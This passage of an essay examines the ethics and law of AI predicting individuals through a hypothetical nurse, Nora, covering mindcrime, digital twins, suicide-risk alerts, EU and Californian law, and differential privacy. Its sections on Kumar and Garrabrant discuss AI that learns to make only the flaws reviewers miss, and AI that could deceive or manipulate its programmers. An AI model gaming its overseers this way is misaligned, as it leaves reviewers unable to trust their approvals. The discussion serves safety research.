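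Research on profiling comes closer. *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism* (Wu, Bice and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 420 people about adverts based on their online behaviour, and identified loss of autonomy and restricted behaviour among the harms. In *Google knows me too well!* (Zhang, Strycharz and colleagues, 2025), 685 people looked at their own profiles in Google's My Ad Center, which lists the interests and demographic categories Google has inferred for them. The more accurate people thought their profile was, the more they felt surveilled. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Feeling watched* (2026), which includes this study, reports the same pattern for a more objective measure of accuracy. People who felt more surveilled were keener to change their advert settings, but also more likely to think that protecting their privacy was futile.

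This suggests that accuracy matters to people when they can see it. But the researchers didn't vary the accuracy of the profiles. People who use Google constantly probably have more accurate profiles, and they may feel watched simply because they are online so much. A list of interests also describes the present, so someone who finds it accurate may still doubt that Google can predict what she will do next.

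Seeing the data collected about them can also reassure people. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) cites an earlier study by Farke and colleagues in which people looked at Google's record of their own activity. Afterwards they were less concerned about data collection and saw more benefit in it. This may be because a list of past searches contains few surprises, whereas an accurate guess about something a person never typed is harder to dismiss.

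None of these studies tested whether people told that a system could predict them with 95% accuracy act differently from people told 55%. Naito and Shirado could easily add this comparison to their game, where they deliberately gave no accuracy figure.

### If belief does the harm

If all the harm comes from Nora's belief that a system is predicting her, then a secret predictor causes no harm, and making a predictor less accurate doesn't reduce the harm unless it also changes her belief.

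The Wikipedia figures support the claim about secrecy. The National Security Agency had been collecting data well before June 2013, but readers avoided the articles only after they learned of the collection. Similarly, the number in Nora's file couldn't have made her more cautious in March, because she didn't know about it.

But secrecy is an unreliable protection, because secrets come out, and in Büchi and colleagues' model a scandal is the kind of event that makes people hold back. A company that secretly predicts its users therefore risks changing how they behave later, even if it has not affected them so far. Keeping particular forecasts secret also doesn't stop people from believing in prediction generally. Players in Study 2 knew only that the predictor was an AI, and they still credited it with 62% accuracy. Someone who knows that her assistant reads her messages may well assume that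 it can predict her, whether or not it does.

The claim about accuracy has even stronger support, because the AI in Naito and Shirado's game could not predict anyone and people gave up money anyway. Secretly reducing a predictor's accuracy could even leave players worse off. If a real predictor is right 80% of the time, players who take only Box B win an average of $2.40, compared with $1.60 for players who take both. If the developer then lowers the accuracy to 50% without telling anyone, players who still trust the predictor and take only Box B average $1.50, while those who take both average $2.50.

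People do adjust their beliefs about an AI's accuracy if they can observe it. In Study 4, the estimates imply that perceived accuracy rose by about one point per round in the group where the predictions became increasingly correct, and fell by slightly more than one point per round in the group where they were right only about half the time. These changes were slow, even though players saw after every round whether the AI had been right. Nora gets no such feedback from an assistant that doesn't show her its forecasts. A cap on accuracy might therefore ease her sense of being predicted if it applied to things she sees, such as adverts and suggestions, but it wouldn't if it applied only to hidden forecasts.

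The developer could also tell her about the cap, but this might not help, because precise information about a risk can make people hold back. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) showed 44 Reddit users comic strips about a tool that estimates how many people fit the personal details in a post. For a woman in the US who plays tennis, the estimate might be 11 million, and each further detail lowers it. Most participants imagined the characters making moderate edits, but some imagined them censoring themselves unnecessarily. The study was about the risk of being identified rather than predicted, and the participants were writing about fictional characters.

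False reassurance might work as well as true reassurance. The company could tell Nora that her assistant cannot predict what she will do next. If she believed it, she would go back to reading job adverts on her phone, and the harm caused by thinking she was being predicted would end. The assistant could still predict her resignation, and it could now use her job searches to do so.

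## When the prediction is a detailed model of a mind

If nobody opens Nora's file and she never hears of it, the forecast may not harm her. Producing it could still have harmed someone else if the program contained a being with its own experiences.

Suppose Nora's AI assistant predicts whether she will resign by running detailed simulations of her from March to June. In the first, she lies awake worrying about money, quarrels with her manager and decides to leave. The assistant records the result, deletes the simulation and starts another, in which her mother falls ill. After a thousand runs, it saves an estimate of how likely she is to resign. The real Nora has noticed nothing, but if the simulated Noras could feel anything, the assistant has put a thousand beings through months of distress and then deleted them.

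The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of harm "mind crime", now often written mindcrime. It means harm done to a simulated mind that is detailed enough to be a moral subject itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), gave an early version of the argument, which has four steps:

1. An AI that has to predict people as accurately as possible will look for whichever model predicts them best.
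2. The best model of a person may be a detailed simulation of her mind.
3. A simulation that detailed may have experiences.
4. Putting it through unpleasant events, or deleting it, may then harm it.

Yudkowsky supports the second step with an analogy from astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions using cycles and epicycles that looked nothing like the solar system. Later astronomers made far better predictions by tracking a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and they discovered Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An AI might likewise move from using rules of thumb about people to simulating them.

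The victim in this argument is the simulation, not Nora. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on an AI alignment website, stresses that the model only has to be a person, not the same person as its subject. A detailed simulation of a nurse who never existed would matter just as much. So the argument is about how a system predicts, not how accurately. A cap on individual lift would let the assistant simulate a thousand imaginary average nurses, but could forbid a simple statistical model of Nora's messages, which harms nobody.

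There could also be far more victims than people predicted, since an AI might simulate each person many times. *Law without law* (2017) quotes an earlier warning that an AI built only to answer questions might have reason to simulate trillions of humans, and so cause great destruction "just by thinking".

### How much detail a prediction needs

Most successful predictions don't involve anything like a simulated mind. Regression models inferred people's politics from their Facebook likes without one. Neal describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor surveys some of a city's residents and then predicts that everyone will choose as the majority did, without modelling anybody's thoughts.

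Extra detail doesn't always improve predictions. In the study of shopping decisions, a short profile predicted people better than their full survey histories did. Even a perfect simulation of Nora's mind couldn't be used to predict whether her mother will fall ill in April.

The second step is more plausible for nearly perfect prediction. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal argued that some actions are easy to predict, but that predicting others very accurately would require knowing almost every detail of someone's memories and inclinations and using them to simulate her. This may be physically impossible if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. If it is possible, Neal thinks the simulation would be conscious, assuming functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made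 of.

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a detailed simulation of the participant's mind, someone looking at the two boxes can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the second box or leave it empty. So Neal, who would take both boxes from an ordinary predictor, would take only the second from this one.

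Making simulations less accurate wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm. Suppose each simulation of Nora gives the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority answer of eleven simulations is then right 92% of the time, so a company with a crude simulator has a reason to run it more often.

An efficient AI might avoid simulating anyone in particular. It could assign probabilities to Nora being content or fed up and calculate with those probabilities, instead of running a separate Nora for each mood. Yudkowsky replies that the parts of a model labelled "abstract" still take part in the computation, and the whole may be sentient. This is a fair warning against assuming that abstraction makes a model safe, but it gives no reason to think such a model is probably sentient.

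### Whether a simulation could be harmed

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 66 experts gave a median estimate of 90% that a computer could in principle have experiences. Many cited a link between experience and how a system is organised, which sceptics questioned. But even if a computer could have experiences, for instance by emulating a whole brain, a program that forecasts resignations may not have any.

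Asking the simulation whether it is conscious wouldn't settle the question. An accurate model of Nora would answer yes because Nora would, but a program that merely copied the answer from her old messages would give the same reply.

Yudkowsky proposed looking for a "nonperson predicate", a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test can fail to clear any number of harmless programs, as long as it never clears a person. Clearing simple arithmetic is easy, but a useful test would also have to clear some good models of people. It couldn't work by running the program, because if the program were a person, the harm would already have occurred. An AI searching for the best predictor among the approved programs might settle on one of the few persons the test had wrongly cleared.

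In comments on Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system could avoid the worst cases with only a basic grasp of what people would object to, and could ask about doubtful ones. Yudkowsky answered that the system might have to model people in detail to learn this. Christiano's position seems stronger for a forecast like Nora's, because a system could tell without a theory of consciousness that a thousand simulated springs are a more doubtful case than a regression, which isn't doubtful at all.

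If some simulations are sentient, the harm depends on what happens to them. Arbital suggests that beings which end without suffering would be a less severe problem, and that developers could store simulations instead of discarding them and keep most of them happy. But keeping them happy would limit what developers could predict. To find out how Nora would cope with her mother's death, the assistant would have to put the simulated Nora through that loss.

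### Building AI that knows less about people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that avoids the problem by never modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. Arbital takes "behaviorist" from the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. A behaviorist genie could still be extremely good with materials and machines.

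Yudkowsky was also concerned about dangers other than mindcrime. An AI with only crude models of its programmers would find it harder to deceive or manipulate them. If it also couldn't model AI minds, it would have more trouble redesigning itself, and it couldn't imagine a hostile superintelligence in enough detail to come under its influence.

These aims call for different restrictions. A simple statistical model of Nora's messages can't suffer, so it could belong to the approved class. But if it is accurate, a company can still use it to manipulate her. To prevent manipulation, the approved models would also have to be inaccurate.

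The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because the AI would have to recognise every time it was modelling a human. Even reading the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant. Christiano thought it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of performance for safety. He also thought that an AI that was safe until it started thinking about people must have a deeper fault, which would cause trouble sooner or later.

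Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argued more broadly for research on AI that doesn't model humans. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system and has people check the design. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good but isn't, much as a student who studies only past exam papers may pass without knowing the subject.

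Suppose 10 of 100 designs have a serious flaw, and the reviewers spot 9 of them. They approve the other 91, only one of which is flawed. If the AI has learned to make only the kinds of mistake that reviewers overlook, the reviewers approve all 100, including the 10 flawed ones. Their approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is sound, even though they are just as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If developers accidentally reverse the goal of an AI that knows what people value, it might pursue what people most want to avoid. The same error in an AI that knows only about puzzles would probably do less damage. They add that an AI that cares about human values could attract threats from anyone who wants to manipulate it, and that modelling humans makes mindcrime more likely.

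Most of this concerns knowledge of people in general. An AI needs no individual lift to exploit blind spots that reviewers share, so a cap on lift would leave most of the problem in place. The cap would help more if a single person, such as Nora's manager, did all the checking.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive. Much of what people want from AI depends on what people are like, and it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to human preferences. Even a puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. They also accept that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

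Human oversight creates another difficulty, because an AI learns about its overseers from their feedback. Engineers who tell an AI only whether its bridge design holds up reveal little about themselves. If they also judge how it reasoned, which is a sensible precaution, their feedback reveals much more about how people think. Developers may therefore have to choose between an AI that knows little about humans and one that humans have supervised closely. They have that choice in physics or engineering, but an AI that writes adverts has to know about people however they supervise it.

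### Models trained on human writing

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn mainly from human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this involves modelling people from the start. They gave the beginning of a story to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been trained only to predict text. In the story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and in the model's continuation he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what each character knows and wants.

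A language model can model people before anyone asks it about Nora. To build a behaviorist genie, developers would probably have to start again with different training data.

It doesn't follow that these models contain anyone who can be harmed. A typical language model does about as much calculation per word when it imitates Nora as when it writes a recipe. If imitating her creates a sentient being, writing dialogue for an invented nurse may well do so too. Any such worry therefore applies to language models generally and gives little reason to single out predictions of real people.

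Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compare a language model to an author, and the assistant that users talk to, such as Claude, to one of the author's characters. They consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have experiences or moral status. They nevertheless recommend treating the character, not the underlying model, as if it had moral status. One practical reason is that if the model represents its character as mistreated, it may also generate resentful behaviour.

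### Characters and digital twins

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion, because ten exchanges in one conversation might run in ten different data centres, with only the transcript connecting them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the character exists in the conversation, not inside any one copy of the model.

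Keeling and Street compare chatbots with the game Dungeons & Dragons. If Roberta plays a ruthless queen, another player can predict the queen by attributing desires to her. But he can do just as well by thinking about what Roberta wants, so he need not suppose that the queen has a mind. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no equivalent of Roberta, because the language model has no unified psychology of its own. So the best way to predict the character is to attribute beliefs and desires to it, and on one philosophical view, this is enough for the character to have them. They take no position on whether such characters are conscious.

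Having beliefs and desires might be enough for moral status. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a being can have welfare without being conscious, and considers the objection that characters in novels would then have welfare too. It points out that a human inside a simulation would still have beliefs and desires, so a character's simulated surroundings don't rule out its having them. If the paper is right, a digital twin could have moral status even if it felt nothing.

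In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) say that a system has a "functional self" if it attributes things to itself, remembers a past as its own, has a picture of itself, and has goals, and if all of this guides what it does. A convincing character is not enough. A system with Nora's personality but none of her memories would only resemble her. If it held her memories, beliefs and goals as its own and acted on them as she does, it would have the same functional self as Nora but would still be a separate candidate for moral concern.

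They illustrate their test with an agent that says it likes chocolate. If it later doesn't choose chocolate when offered several foods, the description is only a report. Today's digital twins look doubtful by a similar standard, since giving them a person's interviews and survey answers didn't help them match that person's choices in games for money.

On this account, predicting someone is also different from becoming like her. Nora's assistant stores her messages as facts about Nora, not as its own memories, so even a complete record of her life wouldn't give it her functional self. An agent that started with her memories as its own and then lived through several simulated months would be a much stronger candidate for having that self, and deleting it would destroy all the memories it had formed in that time.

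Yoshizawa and Kanai propose precautions in proportion to the evidence, such as making changes to an agent's memory reversible where possible, but they don't think developers would have to stop shutting such systems down. They also take seriously the rival view that only beings capable of good or bad experiences have welfare. On that view, nobody could harm a twin that felt nothing, however faithfully it acted on Nora's memories.

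Developers may often be able to avoid the question without losing accuracy. On the General Social Survey questions, a conventional statistical model predicted people's answers about as accurately as the twins that answered in their place.

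## Predictions that help people and predictions the law bans

A conventional statistical model of Nora can't suffer, and some of its forecasts may help her. If it predicted from her health records that she was likely to have a stroke, she would probably want her doctor to know, and she would want the estimate to be as specific to her as possible. An AI system that refrained from predicting individuals accurately would withhold this forecast as well as the ones she might resent.

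### Forecasts people ask for

People are often bad at predicting their own behaviour. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students estimated 34 days but took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

Suppose Nora plans to finish a nursing course in six weeks, but her last four courses each took one and a half times as long as she had planned. An assistant that knows this can tell her to expect nine weeks, so she can swap some shifts before she falls behind. The average for all nurses would help her much less, so a cap on individual lift would remove most of the benefit.

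An assistant also has to predict people to follow their instructions. If Nora tells it to book the usual train to her mother's, it has to work out which train she would pick, which may not be the most popular one. It makes many such predictions a day, mostly about trivial things, and she can correct the mistakes she sees.

It is harder to say what the assistant should do when Nora hasn't asked for anything. If it noticed her reading job adverts, it might offer to update her CV. That would require roughly the same forecast she would hate her manager to see.

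### Suicide risk and false alarms

Someone at risk of suicide may never ask for a forecast but may later be glad that a doctor had one. Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center built a model that uses routine health records to estimate the chance that a patient will attempt suicide within 30 days. They first ran it without showing doctors the results. According to their *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021), about one in 23 patients in the highest-risk group later had suicidal thoughts noted in their records, and one in 271 attempted suicide.

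In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), Walsh and colleagues then tested the model in three neurology clinics. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or about 8%. Doctors decided to assess the patient's suicide risk 42% of the time when an alert interrupted their work, compared with 4% when the warning only appeared in the patient's chart. The researchers found no record of suicidal thoughts or attempts among the flagged patients over the next 30 days. Most of the alerts were probably false alarms, although records are incomplete and talking to a doctor may have helped some patients.

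This happens even with accurate models, because suicide attempts are rare. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will attempt suicide in the next month, and that a model flags 80% of those 20 and clears 95% of everyone else.

| | Will attempt suicide | Won't attempt suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

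About 97% of the flagged patients won't attempt suicide. If the model cleared 99% of everyone who won't attempt it, instead of 95%, it would still raise about 100 false alarms along with its 16 correct ones. The warnings are still useful, because a flagged patient's risk in the table is about 3%, more than 15 times the average.

Whether 499 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the hospital does when a patient is flagged. If a doctor asks each flagged patient a few questions, most patients lose only a few minutes. If the hospital detained every flagged patient, it would hold 31 people who were in no danger for each one who was. It also matters who gets the warning. The Samaritans' Radar app had a similar aim, but it alerted people's Twitter followers instead of their doctors.

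### When a user may hurt someone

AI companies face the same problem with violence. In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the attacker in June 2025. According to the Star Tribune, the company had considered telling the Canadian police about the account but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for reporting it.

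O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning an attack may not mention the target, the method or the date. Under the new criteria, it would have told the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

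Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia is also suing the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

The automated system had detected an existing violation of OpenAI's rules. To decide whether to call the police, the reviewers also had to predict what the individual user might do next. A company that refused to make such predictions would have to report either every violent conversation, including those of novelists, or none.

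A lower threshold for reporting users would lead to many more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them will carry out a serious attack in the next year. If the company reports 40 of the attackers and one in 100,000 of the other users, the police receive about 5,000 false reports. If it loosens its criteria and reports 45 of the attackers and one in 10,000 of the other users, the police receive about 50,000 false reports. Careful human review can improve these figures, but the looser criteria would give reviewers far more conversations to read.

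Doctors and therapists have faced this choice for longer. In 1969 a student at Berkeley killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist alerted the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

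The ruling shows that refusing to make a prediction doesn't necessarily remove the responsibility for making one, although AI companies, unlike therapists, have no professional standard for what they should have foreseen. A company liable only for the dangers it had identified would have a reason not to look for them, while one liable for every danger it could have identified would have a reason to report far too many people.

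### Collecting, predicting and acting

A law can restrict collecting data about people, making predictions from the data, or acting on those predictions. For example, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars employers, with a few exceptions, from requesting or buying genetic information about their staff. An employer without this information can't use it to predict who will fall ill.

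The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers all three stages. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person's characteristics, for instance to predict their health, behaviour or work performance. If Nora lived in the EU, the assistant's calculation in March would count as profiling, even though nobody opened the file.

The GDPR generally allows profiling if the company has a legal basis for it, such as Nora's consent. But the company couldn't reuse her data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. Nora let the assistant read her messages so that it could sort her mail. Forecasting her career is arguably an incompatible purpose, and if so, the forecast would be unlawful even if it were accurate.

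Article 22 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, including profiling, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22 would apply if the hospital's software dismissed Nora because of the forecast, but generally not if her manager considered the forecast properly and made up his own mind.

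In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this rule to some predictions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 still doesn't cover a score that nobody uses.

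The EU is now revising the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. In May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, restored the right in its own draft. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the Council's wording keeps automated decisions forbidden in principle, which is how the Court of Justice had interpreted Article 22. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, but Lexie White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. The existing Article 22 applies until a new text becomes law. Both proposed versions concern decisions, so neither would ban a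 forecast that isn't used to make one.

### The EU ban on predicting crimes

The EU's AI Act comes closer to banning a prediction itself. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. It also prohibits selling a system for this purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text keeps this ban. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

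The use is unlawful even if nobody arrests or questions the person. By contrast, the same article bans social scoring only if the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The ban on crime prediction also doesn't depend on accuracy, so a system that predicted crimes almost perfectly from people's profiles would still be illegal.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban exists because people should be judged on what they have done, not on what a system predicts they will do. In an example the law firm Wiggin cites from the Commission's guidelines, the police may not use an AI system that predicts criminal behaviour solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

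But the ban has wide gaps. It doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen, as long as they don't profile individuals, or predictions of minor offences that aren't criminal. The AI Act as a whole doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. Police may also use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban applies to private companies mainly when they act for the authorities or have a legal duty to screen people, as banks do for money laundering. It probably doesn't cover a company that examines what users have written about violence under its own policy.

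A permitted system can also be quite inaccurate. The Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate offenders' risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The justice ministry told the service to fix the system or stop using it. If a tool like this supports a human assessment based on proven crimes, the AI Act classes it as high-risk instead of banning it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed most duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

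The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital would break this rule if it used a camera system to judge from Nora's face whether she was unhappy in her job, even if her manager ignored the result. But the rule covers her present emotions, so it wouldn't stop the hospital from using her shift swaps to predict whether she will resign.

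### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are used in important decisions although, like forecasts, they are hard to verify.

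A company would have to justify such inferences in advance by showing that:

- the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. This would partly solve Nora's problem. She can't prove in March that a forecast about June is wrong, but she could object that the method is often wrong about people like her, or that her private messages are not an acceptable basis for deciding who gets training.

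Under this proposal, a forecast must be accurate to be reasonable, but accuracy is not enough. A forecast from Nora's messages could be right 95% of the time and still be unreasonable. People disagree about which data are acceptable. Many would allow a hospital to use medical records but not private messages for suicide alerts, while others would think a doctor should see a message saying goodbye. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's criteria, companies would have to defend their choices in public, but a court or regulator would still have to settle such disagreements.

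### California and France

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, behaviour or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can generally ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself. If the Act covers the company that runs the assistant, Nora could ask to see the number in her file, but she would first have to suspect that it existed.

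Nora could also tell the company to limit its use of sensitive information, which includes the contents of messages sent to other people. The company could then use that information only for a few permitted purposes, such as providing the service an average customer would expect. This right applies only when a business uses sensitive information to infer characteristics about someone. An average customer would probably expect the company to sort her mail, but might not expect it to forecast her resignation.

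Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a business to assess the risks before it systematically observes its employees to infer things such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. A for-profit hospital in California that wanted to forecast resignations this way might have to do this assessment, even if it didn't plan to act on any particular forecast. The requirement doesn't ban the predictions. As in Europe, the rules on automated decisions apply only when a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone.

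France has gone much further, but only for judges and court clerks. A 2019 law forbids anyone to reuse their names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Someone who used published judgments to forecast how a named judge would rule on an asylum case could break this law even if they never showed anyone the forecast.

The French rule comes closest to making mere prediction an offence. But France's Constitutional Council upheld it on the grounds that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them, or let people choose the court most likely to favour them. The ban is therefore a precaution against what people might do with the forecasts. It also makes it harder for the public to find out whether particular judges are biased, which is a considerable drawback given how much power judges have over others.

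### Purpose, consent and accuracy

The French law and the EU's crime ban can both make a forecast unlawful even if nobody acts on it. The GDPR can too, but only if the company lacks a legal basis or breaks another rule, such as the one against using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. None of these laws forbids a forecast for being too accurate, and where they mention accuracy, they require more of it.

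Consent explains some of the differences between acceptable and unacceptable predictions. Nora can ask how long her course will take, and Article 22 lets a person agree to an automated decision. But consent doesn't explain the crime ban, which the police couldn't avoid by asking people to agree to a prediction. Nor does it explain why OpenAI might be right to tell the police about a user who would never have agreed to that.

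The purpose of a prediction explains more about whether it helps people or is banned. The same forecast of Nora's resignation could help her write a CV or help the hospital decide whom to stop training, and the same suicide model could lead to a conversation or a detention. The ban on inferring emotions at work has an exception for medical and safety purposes, but none for employees who consent or for systems that work well.

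A good purpose doesn't always make a prediction legal either, since the EU bans some predictions even when they are meant to prevent crime. Police may use AI to help assess whether someone was involved in a crime if a human assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to that crime. They may not use AI to predict, solely from his age, his car and where he lives, that he will commit one. That prediction relies on his resemblance to other people who broke the law, which he can do little about, rather than on evidence of actions he can answer for.

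## Training models to predict individuals less well

None of these laws forbids a forecast for being too accurate, so developers would have to set any cap on accuracy. They could change the data a model receives or the trained model itself, which might reduce its latent ability to predict Nora. They could also have the model decline requests or blur its answers, but that would leave the ability intact.

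### Withholding personal data

If a developer kept records about Nora out of the training data, the model couldn't repeat her address or one of her old posts from memory. But this would hardly affect the forecast of her resignation, because the assistant reads her messages when it runs and interprets them using what it learned from other people's writing. If the developer removed that writing too, the result would be something like the behaviorist genie rather than a language model.

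A model can also look people up. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) describes models that do this with social media accounts. According to *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), ordinary language models can infer private attributes from the adverts a platform shows someone, because the platform chose them based on its own guesses about that person.

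Deleting the assistant's memory of Nora would weaken its predictions about her much more, because forecasts like those in the smartwatch study depend on the person's own history. But deleting it would also erase the record of which train she takes and how long her courses usually last.

The company would have to delete the original records and anything derived from them. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that use past information to build a model of their user, and this model need not keep the wording or even the type of the source records. If Nora deletes an email about a job interview, a note derived from it, such as "unsettled at work", could remain.

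People can also remove clues about themselves from their writing. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. One language model guesses a writer's traits and explains its reasoning, while another shows which words most influence such guesses. A model then rewrites those parts of the text, and the process repeats.

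On a set of artificial online comments, rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits from 71% to 28%. An AI judge scored the rewritten text 87 out of 100 for keeping its meaning, staying readable and not adding false details. An earlier rewriting method scored 88 but only reduced accuracy to 39%. In the same comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newer method scored 11 points lower than the earlier one on text quality.

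The results varied a lot between traits. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 13B, an older open model:

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |

After rewriting, the model still predicts gender more accurately than any other attribute, at 53%. But if men and women are equally common, that is barely better than tossing a coin, so rewriting has removed most of the model's advantage over chance. Yan and colleagues point out that rewriting can't stop a model from guessing when there are only a few possible answers.

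This experiment measured how well models infer present traits, not how well they forecast behaviour. The judge also scored only the text and didn't assess whether a reader could still help its writer. If someone asked whether a medicine is safe at 70 and the age were removed, readers couldn't answer the question. In the comic-strip study of Reddit users, Krsek and colleagues concluded that privacy tools should suggest edits that preserve what the writer is trying to communicate. Participants wrote 132 imagined outcomes, and in 79 of them the character edited a post and avoided being identified.

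### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical guarantee for people whose data a company uses in training. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's record. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

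Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, using Nora's real record instead of a made-up one can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Anyone who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about what her record contained.

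But the model can still predict her. Suppose a researcher asks 400 nurses who often swap shifts whether they left their jobs within three months, and 200 say yes. Changing one nurse's answer changes this count by at most 1. To achieve an ε of 0.1, the researcher can add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10, which is within 30 of zero about 95% of the time. The published count will usually be between 170 and 230, so anyone can see that roughly half of these nurses left.

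Nora's manager can apply that figure to her as soon as he notices her shift swaps, whether or not she took part in the survey. If the researcher surveys 40,000 nurses instead, the same noise provides an equally strong guarantee but changes the estimated rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the prediction is more precise.

Mühlhoff argues in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* that differential privacy can make the problem worse, and he calls it and predictive privacy "antagonists". He says a promise of robust anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive data, which companies then use to train models that predict the same things about everybody else. He makes the same criticism of federated learning, in which people's devices help train a model without sending their raw data to the company.

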